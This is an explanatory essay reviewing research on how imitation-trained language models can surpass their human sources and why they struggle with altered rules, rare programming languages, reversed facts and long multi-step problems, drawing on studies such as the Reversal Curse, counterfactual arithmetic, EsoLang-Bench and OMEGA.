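A small calculation shows why the proof about averages doesn't rule this out. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 10% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 50%. If each wrote 80% of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. If each wrote half the text in both fields, it scores 50%, and if each wrote 80% of the text in the other's field, it scores 26%. Pooling therefore works only where the people who write most about a subject know most about it. Cunningham's counterexample is astrology, where an imitator will answer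 as an astrologer would.

Interpolation, the third mechanism, combines knowledge that is spread across different people. Cunningham's formal example has the same structure as a restaurant bill. One customer knows that a meal costs £20 with dessert and coffee and £15 without the dessert. Another knows that it costs £20 with both and £17 without the coffee. Neither can work out the price without either, but anyone who has read both accounts can subtract £5 and £3 from £20 to get £12. As a real example, Cunningham cites GPT-3, which answered questions fairly well in Catalan although only 0.02% of its training words were Catalan. It could presumably answer some questions that no Catalan speaker could.

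In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put error cancelling and both kinds of pooling into one framework and named them skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. They built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so no model could have seen the facts in pretraining, and created simulated experts who each knew part of it.

In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, fine-tuned on the writing of 100 such experts, answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts' own. In the selection experiment, each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts but wrote mostly about the topics they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

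Generalization was harder. The test questions joined two facts from different experts' fields. For example, a question might ask for the mayor of the town where someone was born, when one expert knows the town and another knows its mayor. Abreu and colleagues used a larger model for this, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and showed it 80,000 joined facts, each within a single expert's field. Despite near-perfect scores on the separate facts, the model directly answered 34% of the new questions, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as naming the most likely kind of answer.

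When the model could write out the linking fact first, as a chain of thought, its accuracy rose above 60%. Abreu and colleagues note that this turns generalization into selection, because each step is a question that some expert could answer. Writing out the steps therefore makes pooled knowledge much easier to use, at least in small models with made-up facts.

### Signs of quality and unnoticed patterns

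A user can also prompt a model for better work than usual. If good and bad examples carry different labels in the training data, a network has to learn what distinguishes them to predict them well, and the user can then ask for the good kind. This route isn't among Cunningham's five, although Sutskever's example of an imagined person of great insight relies on it. Zhang and colleagues describe one version, Decision Transformer, which learns from recorded sequences of actions and how well each turned out. A user can ask it for a higher score than any in the records, and it can sometimes outperform the best recorded sequence. The chess networks could not have used this route, since they were trained without ratings.

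Within the range of quality in the training data, this amounts to choosing better writers to imitate. Beyond that range, the network has to extrapolate from the difference between good and better writing, and a request for an essay better than any ever written may just produce one that sounds impressive.

Cunningham's fourth mechanism is priors, a network's assumptions about the patterns behind its data. People and networks can reach different conclusions from the same observations, and sometimes the network's will be closer to the truth. A model trained on astronomical records might pick up a cycle that no astronomer had noticed. Cunningham offered this as a hypothetical and in 2023 knew of no clear case in a language model.

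*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) offers some evidence from a benchmark called BrainBench. Each question pairs a recent abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy in which the result has been altered. Human experts choose the version they think is real, and a model's choice is the version it predicts better. The models chose correctly more often than the experts, and a model with further training on neuroscience did better still.

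This is close to Yudkowsky's example of the results section, though answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than predicting a result from scratch. Scores on the benchmark also don't show whether a model found a pattern that neuroscientists had missed or remembered more of their papers than any one of them could. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, so what they learned did not depend on reading text in the order people do.

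The evidence for news, the other case in Yudkowsky's essay, is more recent and less direct. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* accepted several developers' claims that their systems were beating prediction markets. These systems are usually frontier models such as ChatGPT or Claude in a harness built for forecasting. Their success suggests that people are far from the limit of what is predictable, but it doesn't show how much of the models' skill came from predicting text.

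The fifth mechanism, tacit knowledge, works because people can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. A model that has learned their judgements can search for something they would rate highly. Cunningham cites models trained on people's ratings of summaries. Readers preferred these models' summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He doubts that the comparison was quite fair, since the human writers may not have been aiming at what the raters wanted. The ratings are also a separate signal of quality, so this mechanism goes beyond strict imitation.

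### How far beyond people this reaches

"Better than people" can mean several things, and Cunningham distinguishes four standards:

- **Weak:** the model's error is smaller than the average person's.
- **Medium:** its error is smaller than that of everyone's answers averaged together.
- **Strong:** its error is smaller than that of the best single person.
- **Super-strong:** its error is smaller than that of whoever is best on each separate question.

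Imitation can meet the strong standard. Chess networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 outplayed all of those players, and in the denoising experiment, GPT-2 scored over 80% although each simulated expert knew only 20% of the facts. But about 20 of the 100 experts knew any given fact, and the chance that none of them knew it was about one in five billion. Someone who always asked an expert who knew the answer would have scored almost 100%, so the model fell short of the super-strong standard. Selection cannot meet that standard either, because it works by finding someone who already has the answer.

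Cunningham thinks only interpolation, priors or tacit knowledge could take a model past the super-strong standard. Abreu and colleagues' joined facts are a small experimental example, since the model answered some questions that no expert could. Even there, the answers followed from what the experts collectively knew, and the same is true of the restaurant bill.

Whether that counts as going beyond what people jointly know depends on whether joint knowledge includes everything that follows from it. If it does, the limit rules out very little in mathematics, because every provable theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians have already written down. The hard part is searching for the proof. None of these experiments tested a long search, and Abreu and colleagues say that their framework leaves out the discovery of new skills. The limit is tighter for facts about the physical world, because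 if existing observations have no bearing on an experiment, pooling them will not reveal its result.

### Why an ability may not show in the output

A model can learn something that improves its predictions and still not use it to answer a question. Cunningham illustrates this with two prompts about Venus. The first asks where Venus will be on 16 June. The second is the start of a report for the model to complete, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". Suppose the model has learned a pattern in the planet's motion that astronomers haven't noticed. People would answer the first prompt using human theory, so a good predictor gives the theory's answer, including any mistakes. An observation report depends on where Venus actually was, so the same model should complete the second prompt more accurately.

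Yudkowsky explains the same effect by comparing the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess which errors that person will make. When she plays that person, she makes the same errors, but they are little evidence of her own ability. Likewise, some of a base model's mistakes are predictions of the writer's errors, while others come from gaps in the model's own knowledge. Readers cannot tell which kind a mistake is from the wrong answer alone.

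The opposite problem also occurs, because much human text takes hours of thought and revision. Yudkowsky points out that a person can spend an hour on a rap battle, while the network has to predict each word of it in a fixed number of steps. It may therefore need unusual ability in some respects just to produce ordinary-looking text. In a forum exchange in *Goal oriented cognition in “a single forward pass”*, dxu asks whether a model would then reach human-level intelligence internally before its output matched human output, and habryka replies that it would develop many "vastly superhuman" capabilities, such as remembering far more facts than any person. The examples are plausible, but they all involve tasks where computers have obvious advantages, and they don't show that the model would be better at judgement or planning.

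BrainBench avoids some of this ambiguity by examining a model's probabilities instead of its answers. *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (Ranard, 2026) proposes a test of how well a model can describe what it expects to come next. The model reads part of a technical paper and writes a forecast of what follows, such as the rest of an equation. A separate model then assigns a probability to the hidden text, once with the forecast and once without it. The forecast is informative if it raises that probability by more than an extra stretch of the paper's recent text would.

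## Why unfamiliar wording, rules and notation cause errors

Networks with the same pretraining loss can behave quite differently on problems that don't occur in human text, so a low loss doesn't show which rule a network has learned. Arithmetic is a simple example.

In base 10, 34 + 25 = 59. In base 9, the sum is 60, because 4 + 5 makes nine, which is written as 0 with 1 carried to the next column. A network trained on base-10 sums might learn a procedure for adding in any base or one that works only in base 10. It could also memorize a table of answers, since there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. All three methods predict base-10 sums perfectly and have the same loss, but only the first gives 60 when the sum is in base 9.

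The web contains some base-9 arithmetic, but errors on it would have little effect on a network's average training loss. Suppose one sum in a million is in base 9, and a network gives the right answers to those sums a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.99. Its loss is 4.6 higher on each of them, but its average loss over all sums rises by less than 0.000005. Training could easily leave these errors uncorrected.

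Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that large language models should be studied in the "saturation regime", where a model's loss on new text from the same distribution is as low as it can be. In one experiment, they trained small networks on strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb, which have equal numbers of a's and b's and never have an a after a b. They then gave the networks eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule and checked whether the completed strings still followed the first. To use a shorter prompt as an example, a network given abaa can still follow the first rule by adding bb.

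On the rule-breaking prompts, the networks balanced the letter counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. Reizinger and colleagues also trained two versions with extra examples, one with examples chosen to teach this behaviour and the other with examples chosen to prevent it. All three versions reached the same minimal loss on ordinary strings, but their success on the rule-breaking prompts differed widely.

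Untrained networks never made the letter counts equal, so ordinary training had produced some ability to apply the first rule outside its usual setting, although the loss didn't reward it. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this ability to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to settle on some solutions rather than others. A model may therefore succeed on unfamiliar problems despite underdetermination, but someone has to test it on them to find out.

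### Arithmetic in base 9 and other altered tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran such tests on eleven tasks. They kept the general procedure for each task but changed a condition people usually take for granted. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks, though many occur in real life. One used guitars with unusual tunings, and another used chess with the knights and bishops swapped at the start.

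The table shows two-digit addition results for the version of GPT-4 released in March 2023. In the comprehension check, the model had to give the next number in the given base.

| Base | Correct, answering directly | Correct, reasoning step by step | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 100.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 91.0% |
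| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, but it got most base-9 sums wrong. The same thing happened with "ThonPy", an invented language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 worked out the results of 73.5% of the Python programs and 24.8% of the ThonPy ones, although it passed 90.9% of simple checks on the new numbering. GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a mid-sized version of Google's PaLM 2 also did worse on most of the altered tasks.

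In most tasks, though, the models did better than chance under the new conditions, and models that did better on the ordinary version tended to do better on the altered one. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation coexist in the same model. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 8. They emphasise the gap that remained in base 9, but I find the improvement just as informative, because examples in a prompt don't change a model's parameters. GPT-4 must already have had most of what it needed to add in base 9, which the plain instruction didn't elicit.

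The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model, since base-11 addition involves an extra digit and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Wu and colleagues didn't test people, so it is hard to say how much of GPT-4's drop is peculiar to language models. They suggest that people might do worse on unfamiliar versions under time pressure but could manage them with enough time, which is plausible for base-9 addition on paper.

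### Common answers and common tasks

How common a variation is seems to affect accuracy, as well as how close it is to the familiar case. GPT-4 did arithmetic better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Among altered guitar tunings, it did best with drop D, a popular alternative. When Wu and colleagues changed the directions on a map, swapping north and south usually reduced accuracy the least, perhaps because some plotting software draws its vertical axis upside down.

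*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) studied such frequency effects directly. In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one, though the decoding procedure was the same. The frequency of the task mattered too. GPT-4 was better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

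Bayes' rule helps to explain the cipher result. For a prompt x and a possible answer y,

p(y | x) ∝ p(y) · p(x | y)

The first factor is how common the answer is in general, and the second is how well it fits the prompt. Only one message fits a given cipher text exactly, so a perfect decoder would give every other message a second factor of zero, and it wouldn't matter how common each message was. An imprecise decoder gives near misses a second factor above zero. If its second factor is 100 times higher for the right message than for a near miss, but the near miss is 1,000 times more common, the near miss will come out ten times more probable.

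Favouring common answers lowers a model's loss when the evidence is unclear, just as favouring common words helps a reader guess what a misspelt word was meant to be. It causes mistakes when the prompt determines the answer exactly but the model cannot reliably work it out. Better reasoning should therefore reduce this effect, and to some extent it has. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated their tests on o1, OpenAI's first model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but likely answers were still easier for it than unlikely ones.

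### Facts learned in one direction

A model can also fail to recall a fact when a question reverses the order in which the training text presented it. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example answering that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When given the parent's name and asked for the child, it was right 33% of the time.

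Frequency probably explains part of this gap, because far more pages are about Tom Cruise than about his mother. To rule that out, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. When the name always came before the description in the training text, the models could not answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" They gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name.

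The training loss again underdetermines what a network learns. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" teaches the network to predict the title from the name, but never requires it to predict the name from the title. A network that stores the connection in both directions therefore has the same loss on that sentence as one that stores it only from name to title. In practice, networks seem to learn only that one direction.

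The models can easily reverse a fact when the sentence is in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores, not in basic logic. Later researchers reduced the failure by also training on text with the order reversed. Developers can get a similar result with synthetic data that states each fact in several ways, and a model with a search tool can look up the answer. The weakness is therefore most likely to persist for rare facts that the corpus states in only one order and the model has to recall unaided.

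### Rewording a familiar problem

Changes much smaller than a new base or a reversed question can also lower scores. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, into templates to vary their names and numbers. Average scores fell when the numbers changed, by several percentage points for some small models but by less than one point for GPT-4o.

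Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores much more, by up to 65 percentage points, though o1-preview, the strongest reasoning model in the comparison, lost less than 20. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

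These two results need different interpretations. A drop after a change of numbers may mean that the model had memorised the original problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) notes that when other researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, some models scored up to 8% lower on them. Memorisation raises the score on the old problems without lowering the score on new ones, so a gap between the two can exaggerate how much the new problems confuse the model. The new numbers may also make the arithmetic harder.

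Contamination cannot easily explain a 65-point drop. However, school problems seldom mention a quantity for no reason, so a reader might reasonably suspect that the small kiwis matter. Some people would subtract them too, and testing people on the same altered problems would show how many.

According to the survey by Song and colleagues, models are also sensitive to the order of information in a prompt and to how a question is framed. They trace such biases to three sources: the biases of the people who wrote the training text, human raters who can reinforce those biases in post-training, and the design of the network. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the order of a prompt can matter even if the training text is unbiased. The argument from imitation predicts errors from the first source, but the design would affect such a network whatever it was trained to do.

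By 2026 the best models had largely caught up with ordinary people on trick questions in text. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many written to mislead. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%. The benchmark's website used to state that they outperformed every model, but that statement is now crossed out. The best model at the time of the statement, Claude Fable, scored 81.9%. Nine people is a small sample, but a gap of less than two points was already small compared with the effects researchers reported in 2023 and 2024.

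### Rules that contradict training

Wu and colleagues changed the conditions of a task but left most of its symbols with their usual meanings. A harder test is to change the meaning of a familiar symbol and give the model the new definition. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, did this with a small version of the programming language C. They gave eleven models a program and a complete set of formal rules for running it, and asked for the final values of its variables.

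They altered the rules in two ways. In the swapped version, plus and minus exchanged meanings, as did other pairs such as "less than" and "greater than". The new-symbol version kept the operations but replaced the usual signs with characters from the rare Caucasian Albanian script. The model had to consult the rules in both versions, but only the swapped version required it to disregard meanings it had already learned.

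The results below are for 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand from standard coding exercises.

| Model | Usual rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen 32B | 93% | 21% | 72% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 71% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 41% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99% | 79% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 97% | 94% |

For every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, the swapped meanings caused more errors than the new symbols. Tokenisation, the way software splits text into tokens, cannot explain this, because the swapped programs used the same characters as ordinary ones and had a median length of 81 tokens, compared with 142 for the programs with rare symbols. The models also understood the notation, since most scored close to 100% when matching individual rules to English descriptions.

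The familiar meaning of plus therefore seems to interfere with the new one, much as common words interfered with GPT-4's decoding. Reasoning step by step did not prevent this, since a model can still treat the plus sign as addition at every step. With the usual rules, such reasoning raised the score of Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special training in reasoning, from 29% to 75%. With the swapped rules, the score went from 4% to 3%.

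The table shows results for rules written in K, a standard notation. Thimmaiah and colleagues also wrote equivalent rules in a more detailed notation that breaks each operation into smaller steps. With swapped meanings, QwQ 32B scored 71% on the K rules but 7% on the more detailed ones, where Gemini scored 98%. A model's score for following new rules can therefore depend heavily on the notation used.

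People also find it hard to ignore a familiar meaning, as when naming the ink colour of the word "red" printed in blue. Thimmaiah and colleagues give no human scores, so interference alone isn't evidence that models differ from people. But I expect a patient programmer with the rules at hand to work through a short program correctly far more often than 7% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, nearly closed the gap on these short programs, so a language model can follow such rules even when they conflict with its training. But on large programs that software had generated at random, its score with the K rules fell from 69% under the usual meanings to 26% under the swapped ones. CosmicAI's *Exploring the question “Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning…”*, a summary from November 2026, describes Gemini as performing reliably on all three of the study's tasks.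 That is too generous, because Gemini scored between 25% and 35% on the third task, which was to write out every step of a program's execution. It scored about as low with the usual rules as with altered ones, so this failure is mainly due to the length of the task.

### Programming languages that few people use

EsoLang-Bench, released in March 2026, uses real but rare programming languages, which avoids the objection to swapped symbols that nobody needs a language in which plus means minus. Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked five models to solve them in Python, in JavaScript and in five esoteric languages, which their inventors designed as jokes or puzzles. The models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. A program passed only if it gave exactly the right output in all six tests.

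The top models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best score in any esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 using up to five attempts, with the output and error messages from each one. Adding three solved examples to the prompt improved scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. When the models had a single attempt, they solved only problems from the easiest of the four levels, with or without those examples.

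Sharma and Chopra attribute much of the gap to a lack of training data. In May 2026 they counted 684,596 GitHub repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck, 125 as Whitespace and 86 as Befunge-98. But the scores don't follow the same order as these counts. The highest score was in Befunge-98, which has less than a twentieth as many repositories as Brainfuck, where the best score was 6.2%. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, although it has more repositories than Befunge-98.

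The designs of the languages explain these differences better. Befunge-98 has commands to read, add and print whole numbers. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, change a cell by one, repeat a loop, and read or print a single character. Even a program that adds 34 and 25 must include its own code to convert characters into numbers and back. Whitespace has number commands much like those of Befunge-98, but programmers write them entirely in spaces, tabs and line breaks. A tokeniser may merge several spaces into one token, so part of the model's difficulty may be producing exactly the right characters.

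The perfect scores in Python show that the models could solve the underlying problems, but they don't separate the effect of an unfamiliar language from the effect of one designed to be difficult. Skilled programmers would also write Python far faster and more accurately than Brainfuck, and the main comparison includes no human scores. A better test would use a new language as convenient as Python but with different words and symbols, and would give programmers the same manual and time as the models.

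The limit of 32,000 tokens per response may also have held the models back, especially if it included their hidden reasoning. They could not write a Python program to translate simpler code into Brainfuck, as a practical programmer might. The results are good evidence that the models of early 2026 could not learn these languages from a manual and a few attempts, but weaker evidence about what the same models could do with more time and tools.

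### Easy questions, repeated and varied

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), the most recent test in this area, gave 18 models 544 elementary questions about text and images. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so it is possible to check whether a model that answers one version can answer the others.

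In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. All five succeeded at least once in every group of variants. But when a model had to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a group, their average score fell to 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%.

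Some of this drop is simple arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, it gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Random errors could therefore produce much of the inconsistency, even if no particular wording is harder for the model. A vote among several answers can cancel random errors, much as a low temperature did for the chess networks, but it cannot correct a wrong rule that the model applies every time.

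Kelly and colleagues also didn't choose easy questions at random. They kept an initial question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if reviewers thought the failure would seem absurd. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but a 4% error rate on the exam isn't an estimate of how often a model fails on easy questions in general. A question counted as easy if most people could answer it, and people also make occasional slips when answering many similar questions.

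Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual questions than with questions about text and symbols. A model that miscounts the mugs in an image may still understand the question. Most of the remaining errors on this exam are therefore poor evidence that unfamiliar wording misleads current models. Text questions account for only a small share of an already low error rate.

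The weakness in vision can be much larger on tests designed to expose it. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reported results on 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the separate regions in a picture. GPT-5.5, the best of six models, solved 9 of the 85 problems (10.6%), and Claude Fable 5 solved 3. Three people took the same test and averaged 96.1%, with the lowest scoring 94.1%. That is a tiny sample, but a bigger one would be unlikely to remove such a large gap. The tests of altered arithmetic and rare programming languages lack human scores on the same problems the models were given.

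## Why longer problems and new combinations of skills are hard

A model that can apply every rule a problem requires can still fail because the problem is long or combines skills the model has only used separately. Someone who can multiply 7 by 49 on paper can, with patience, multiply seven-digit numbers the same way. Language models have often failed at longer versions of problems they could solve when short. This is partly because a network can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, it may learn pieces of solutions instead of the whole procedure, and small errors build up over many steps.

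### A fixed amount of work before each token

The leading language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through the same stack of layers. A network with 80 layers does 80 layers of processing before it produces a token, whether the last word of a proverb or the last digit of a long calculation. Each layer can draw on the whole prompt at once, so a longer prompt gets more computation in total. But a layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so the number of steps the network can do in sequence stays the same.

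That is enough for some long problems. A network could in principle add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. Following a computer program through 500 steps is harder, because each step needs the result of the one before, and nobody knows a general way to complete such a chain in a few rounds.

A network can get around this limit by writing down the program's variables after every step. It can then read them back and use all its layers again for the next step. Five hundred written steps give an 80-layer network at least 40,000 layers of processing in sequence. A chain of thought therefore gives a model extra computation and a place to store results, even if it doesn't explain the answer well.

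Having enough layers doesn't guarantee that training will find the right procedure. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* conjectures that transformers tend to handle longer inputs than those in their training data if a short RASP program solves the task at every length. RASP is a programming language designed to match what a transformer can compute. The conjecture fits most known cases and helped researchers train networks that did much better on long additions.

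### Matching fragments of familiar solutions

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) studied what networks learn instead of the procedure, using three tasks that transformers can represent: multiplying multi-digit numbers, solving logic-grid puzzles, and choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two that are next to each other. They drew each solution as a graph of intermediate results. For 7 × 49, the graph includes 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, 7 × 4 = 28, the sum 28 + 6 = 34 and the answer, 343.

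Without extra training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Dziri and colleagues then fine-tuned the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication questions. It became almost perfect on new questions of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training on worked solutions didn't fix this, and neither did continuing to train long after accuracy on familiar sizes had stopped rising. That longer training cost $50,000 for plain answers and $40,000 for worked solutions.

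Some digits of a product are easy to get without doing the full multiplication. In 387 × 462 = 178,794, the last digit depends only on 7 × 2 = 14, and a rough estimate gives the first digit. The middle digits depend on nearly all the digits of both numbers. The models picked up such shortcuts, so they often got the first and last digits right when the whole answer was wrong.

Dziri and colleagues also found that the pieces of a test solution had appeared much more often in the training data when the model's final answer was correct than when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, and common pieces may also be easier to compute. In another test, a model trained on worked solutions multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size it had not trained on. Of its solutions that reached the correct answer, 82.3% contained at least one mistake in the working, which is harder to explain if the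 model was following the procedure.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that a model relying on this kind of matching can reliably handle new combinations only by swapping fragments that give the same result. If 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 have both led to 8 in the training examples, the model can treat one like the other inside a longer sum. It has no such substitute for a fragment that its training never linked to a familiar one.

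The letter-string experiments by Zhao and colleagues show an odd version of the same weakness. On a new pairing of familiar operations, small models wrote the correct reasoning every time but almost never gave the correct final answer. In another test, models trained only to rotate the letters and then shift them had to shift first and then rotate. Their reasoning was always wrong, but their answers were always right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. The models seem to have learned the steps and the answer as separate patterns.

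Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. That fairly describes their small models, whose training did little to teach them that an operation works the same way wherever it occurs. But *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* reports that larger standard networks with more data do learn to combine skills, as long as the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks well enough. Developers of frontier models train on far more varied combinations than Zhao and colleagues did.

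### How small errors add up

Even a model that has learned the right procedure will sometimes make mistakes. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong, a solution of n steps is correct with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
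| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model that is 99% accurate at each step will therefore fail on most 100-step problems. More encouragingly, the table also shows that cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the model solve problems ten times as long at the same success rate.

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, applied this formula to individual tokens. If every token has some fixed chance of making the answer wrong, the chance that the answer is correct shrinks exponentially with its length. LeCun concluded that models that generate text one token at a time are a dead end. The arithmetic is right, but the assumptions are doubtful. Many tokens could change without harming the answer, and a model that has made a mistake can sometimes notice it and go back.

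A proof by Dziri and colleagues includes a term for such recoveries. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at a step, c the chance of getting back on track after an error, and sₙ the chance of being right after n steps. If both rates stay constant, then

sₙ = (1 − ε) · sₙ₋₁ + c · (1 − sₙ₋₁)

As n grows, sₙ approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume that c is tiny, because a model that continues from a wrong number will rarely reach the right one by luck. Long-run accuracy would then be close to zero. But if a model checks its work and repairs half of its outstanding errors at each step, c is 0.5. With ε at 0.01, its accuracy stays at about 98% however long the problem is.

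Checking can also introduce errors. On the easiest problems in the *OMEGA* tests, Sun and colleagues found that about 38% of the wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, had contained the right answer before the model replaced it. Such mistaken corrections raise ε, so self-correction helps only if a model fixes more errors than it adds.

Imitation has a further difficulty. A learner that copies an expert driver sees the road only from positions that the expert reached. If it drifts towards the verge, it is in a position that its training never covered, and it may make worse mistakes there. The classical analysis, by Ross and Bagnell in 2010, assumes that the learner errs with probability ε at each step while it is still in familiar situations. A first mistake at step t could spoil all the remaining steps, so over T steps the expected damage is at most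 about

ε · T + ε · (T − 1) + … + ε · 1 ≈ εT²/2

The bound therefore grows as εT². With an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, independent mistakes would spoil 0.1 steps on average, compared with about five in this worst case. Researchers found that if single mistakes are recoverable, the growth can fall from T² to T when the learner acts and the expert is asked what to do in the situations it reaches. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage because the model trains on its own attempts and so practices what to do after a mistake.

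Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain imitation can do better than the classical bound suggests. The older analysis looks at the average error per step. Foster and colleagues instead train the learner with the logarithmic loss, the kind used in pretraining, and analyse whole demonstrations. Under certain conditions, the learner's shortfall is then at most roughly

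R · log|Π| / n

where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of strategies the learner could represent, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length T doesn't appear. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with T, so the shortfall grows in proportion to T but still not to T².

The conditions require the expert to always act the same way in the same situation, and the learner to be able to represent the expert's strategy and to use the same parameters at every step. Transformers meet the last condition, but human writers don't meet the first. When an expert's choices vary, growth with T² can remain in the worst case unless mistakes are recoverable. In small experiments with generated text, Foster and colleagues found that length had little effect on the learner's performance, though the results were less clear than in their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari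 game.

This undermines the claim that imitation must fail on long tasks. But the theory compares a learner with an expert only on tasks of the same length as the demonstrations, so it doesn't cover problems longer than any in the training data.

### Harder versions, new combinations and new methods

*OMEGA* is a mathematics benchmark that Sun and colleagues based on Boden's three kinds of creativity. It uses 40 templates from six areas to generate problems at graded levels of difficulty. Four models from early 2025 (DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini) scored close to perfect on the easiest levels, but their scores fell to nearly zero on the hardest.

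Compounding error can't fully explain this decline. On problems about the rank of a matrix, Sun and colleagues sorted the lines of DeepSeek-R1's unsuccessful reasoning into calculations, guesses about the answer and other text. The share of calculation fell from about 65% at the first level of difficulty to less than 40% at the seventh, while guessing increased. The remaining calculations were more accurate at the harder levels, so the model was failing partly because it calculated less.

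Extra attempts didn't help with the hardest problems either. On one family of counting problems, the models' success rate came close to 100% at low difficulty when they had up to 32 attempts, but at level 6 every attempt failed. A standard method could solve the example at that level by tracking only 36 intermediate states, so the solution would easily have fit in the models' output.

Sun and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems for each test. For the exploratory axis, they trained it on the two easiest levels and tested it on harder problems of the same kind. In logic puzzles, its accuracy rose by 61 percentage points on familiar levels and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 to 4 did not improve accuracy on level 5, which stayed at 3%.

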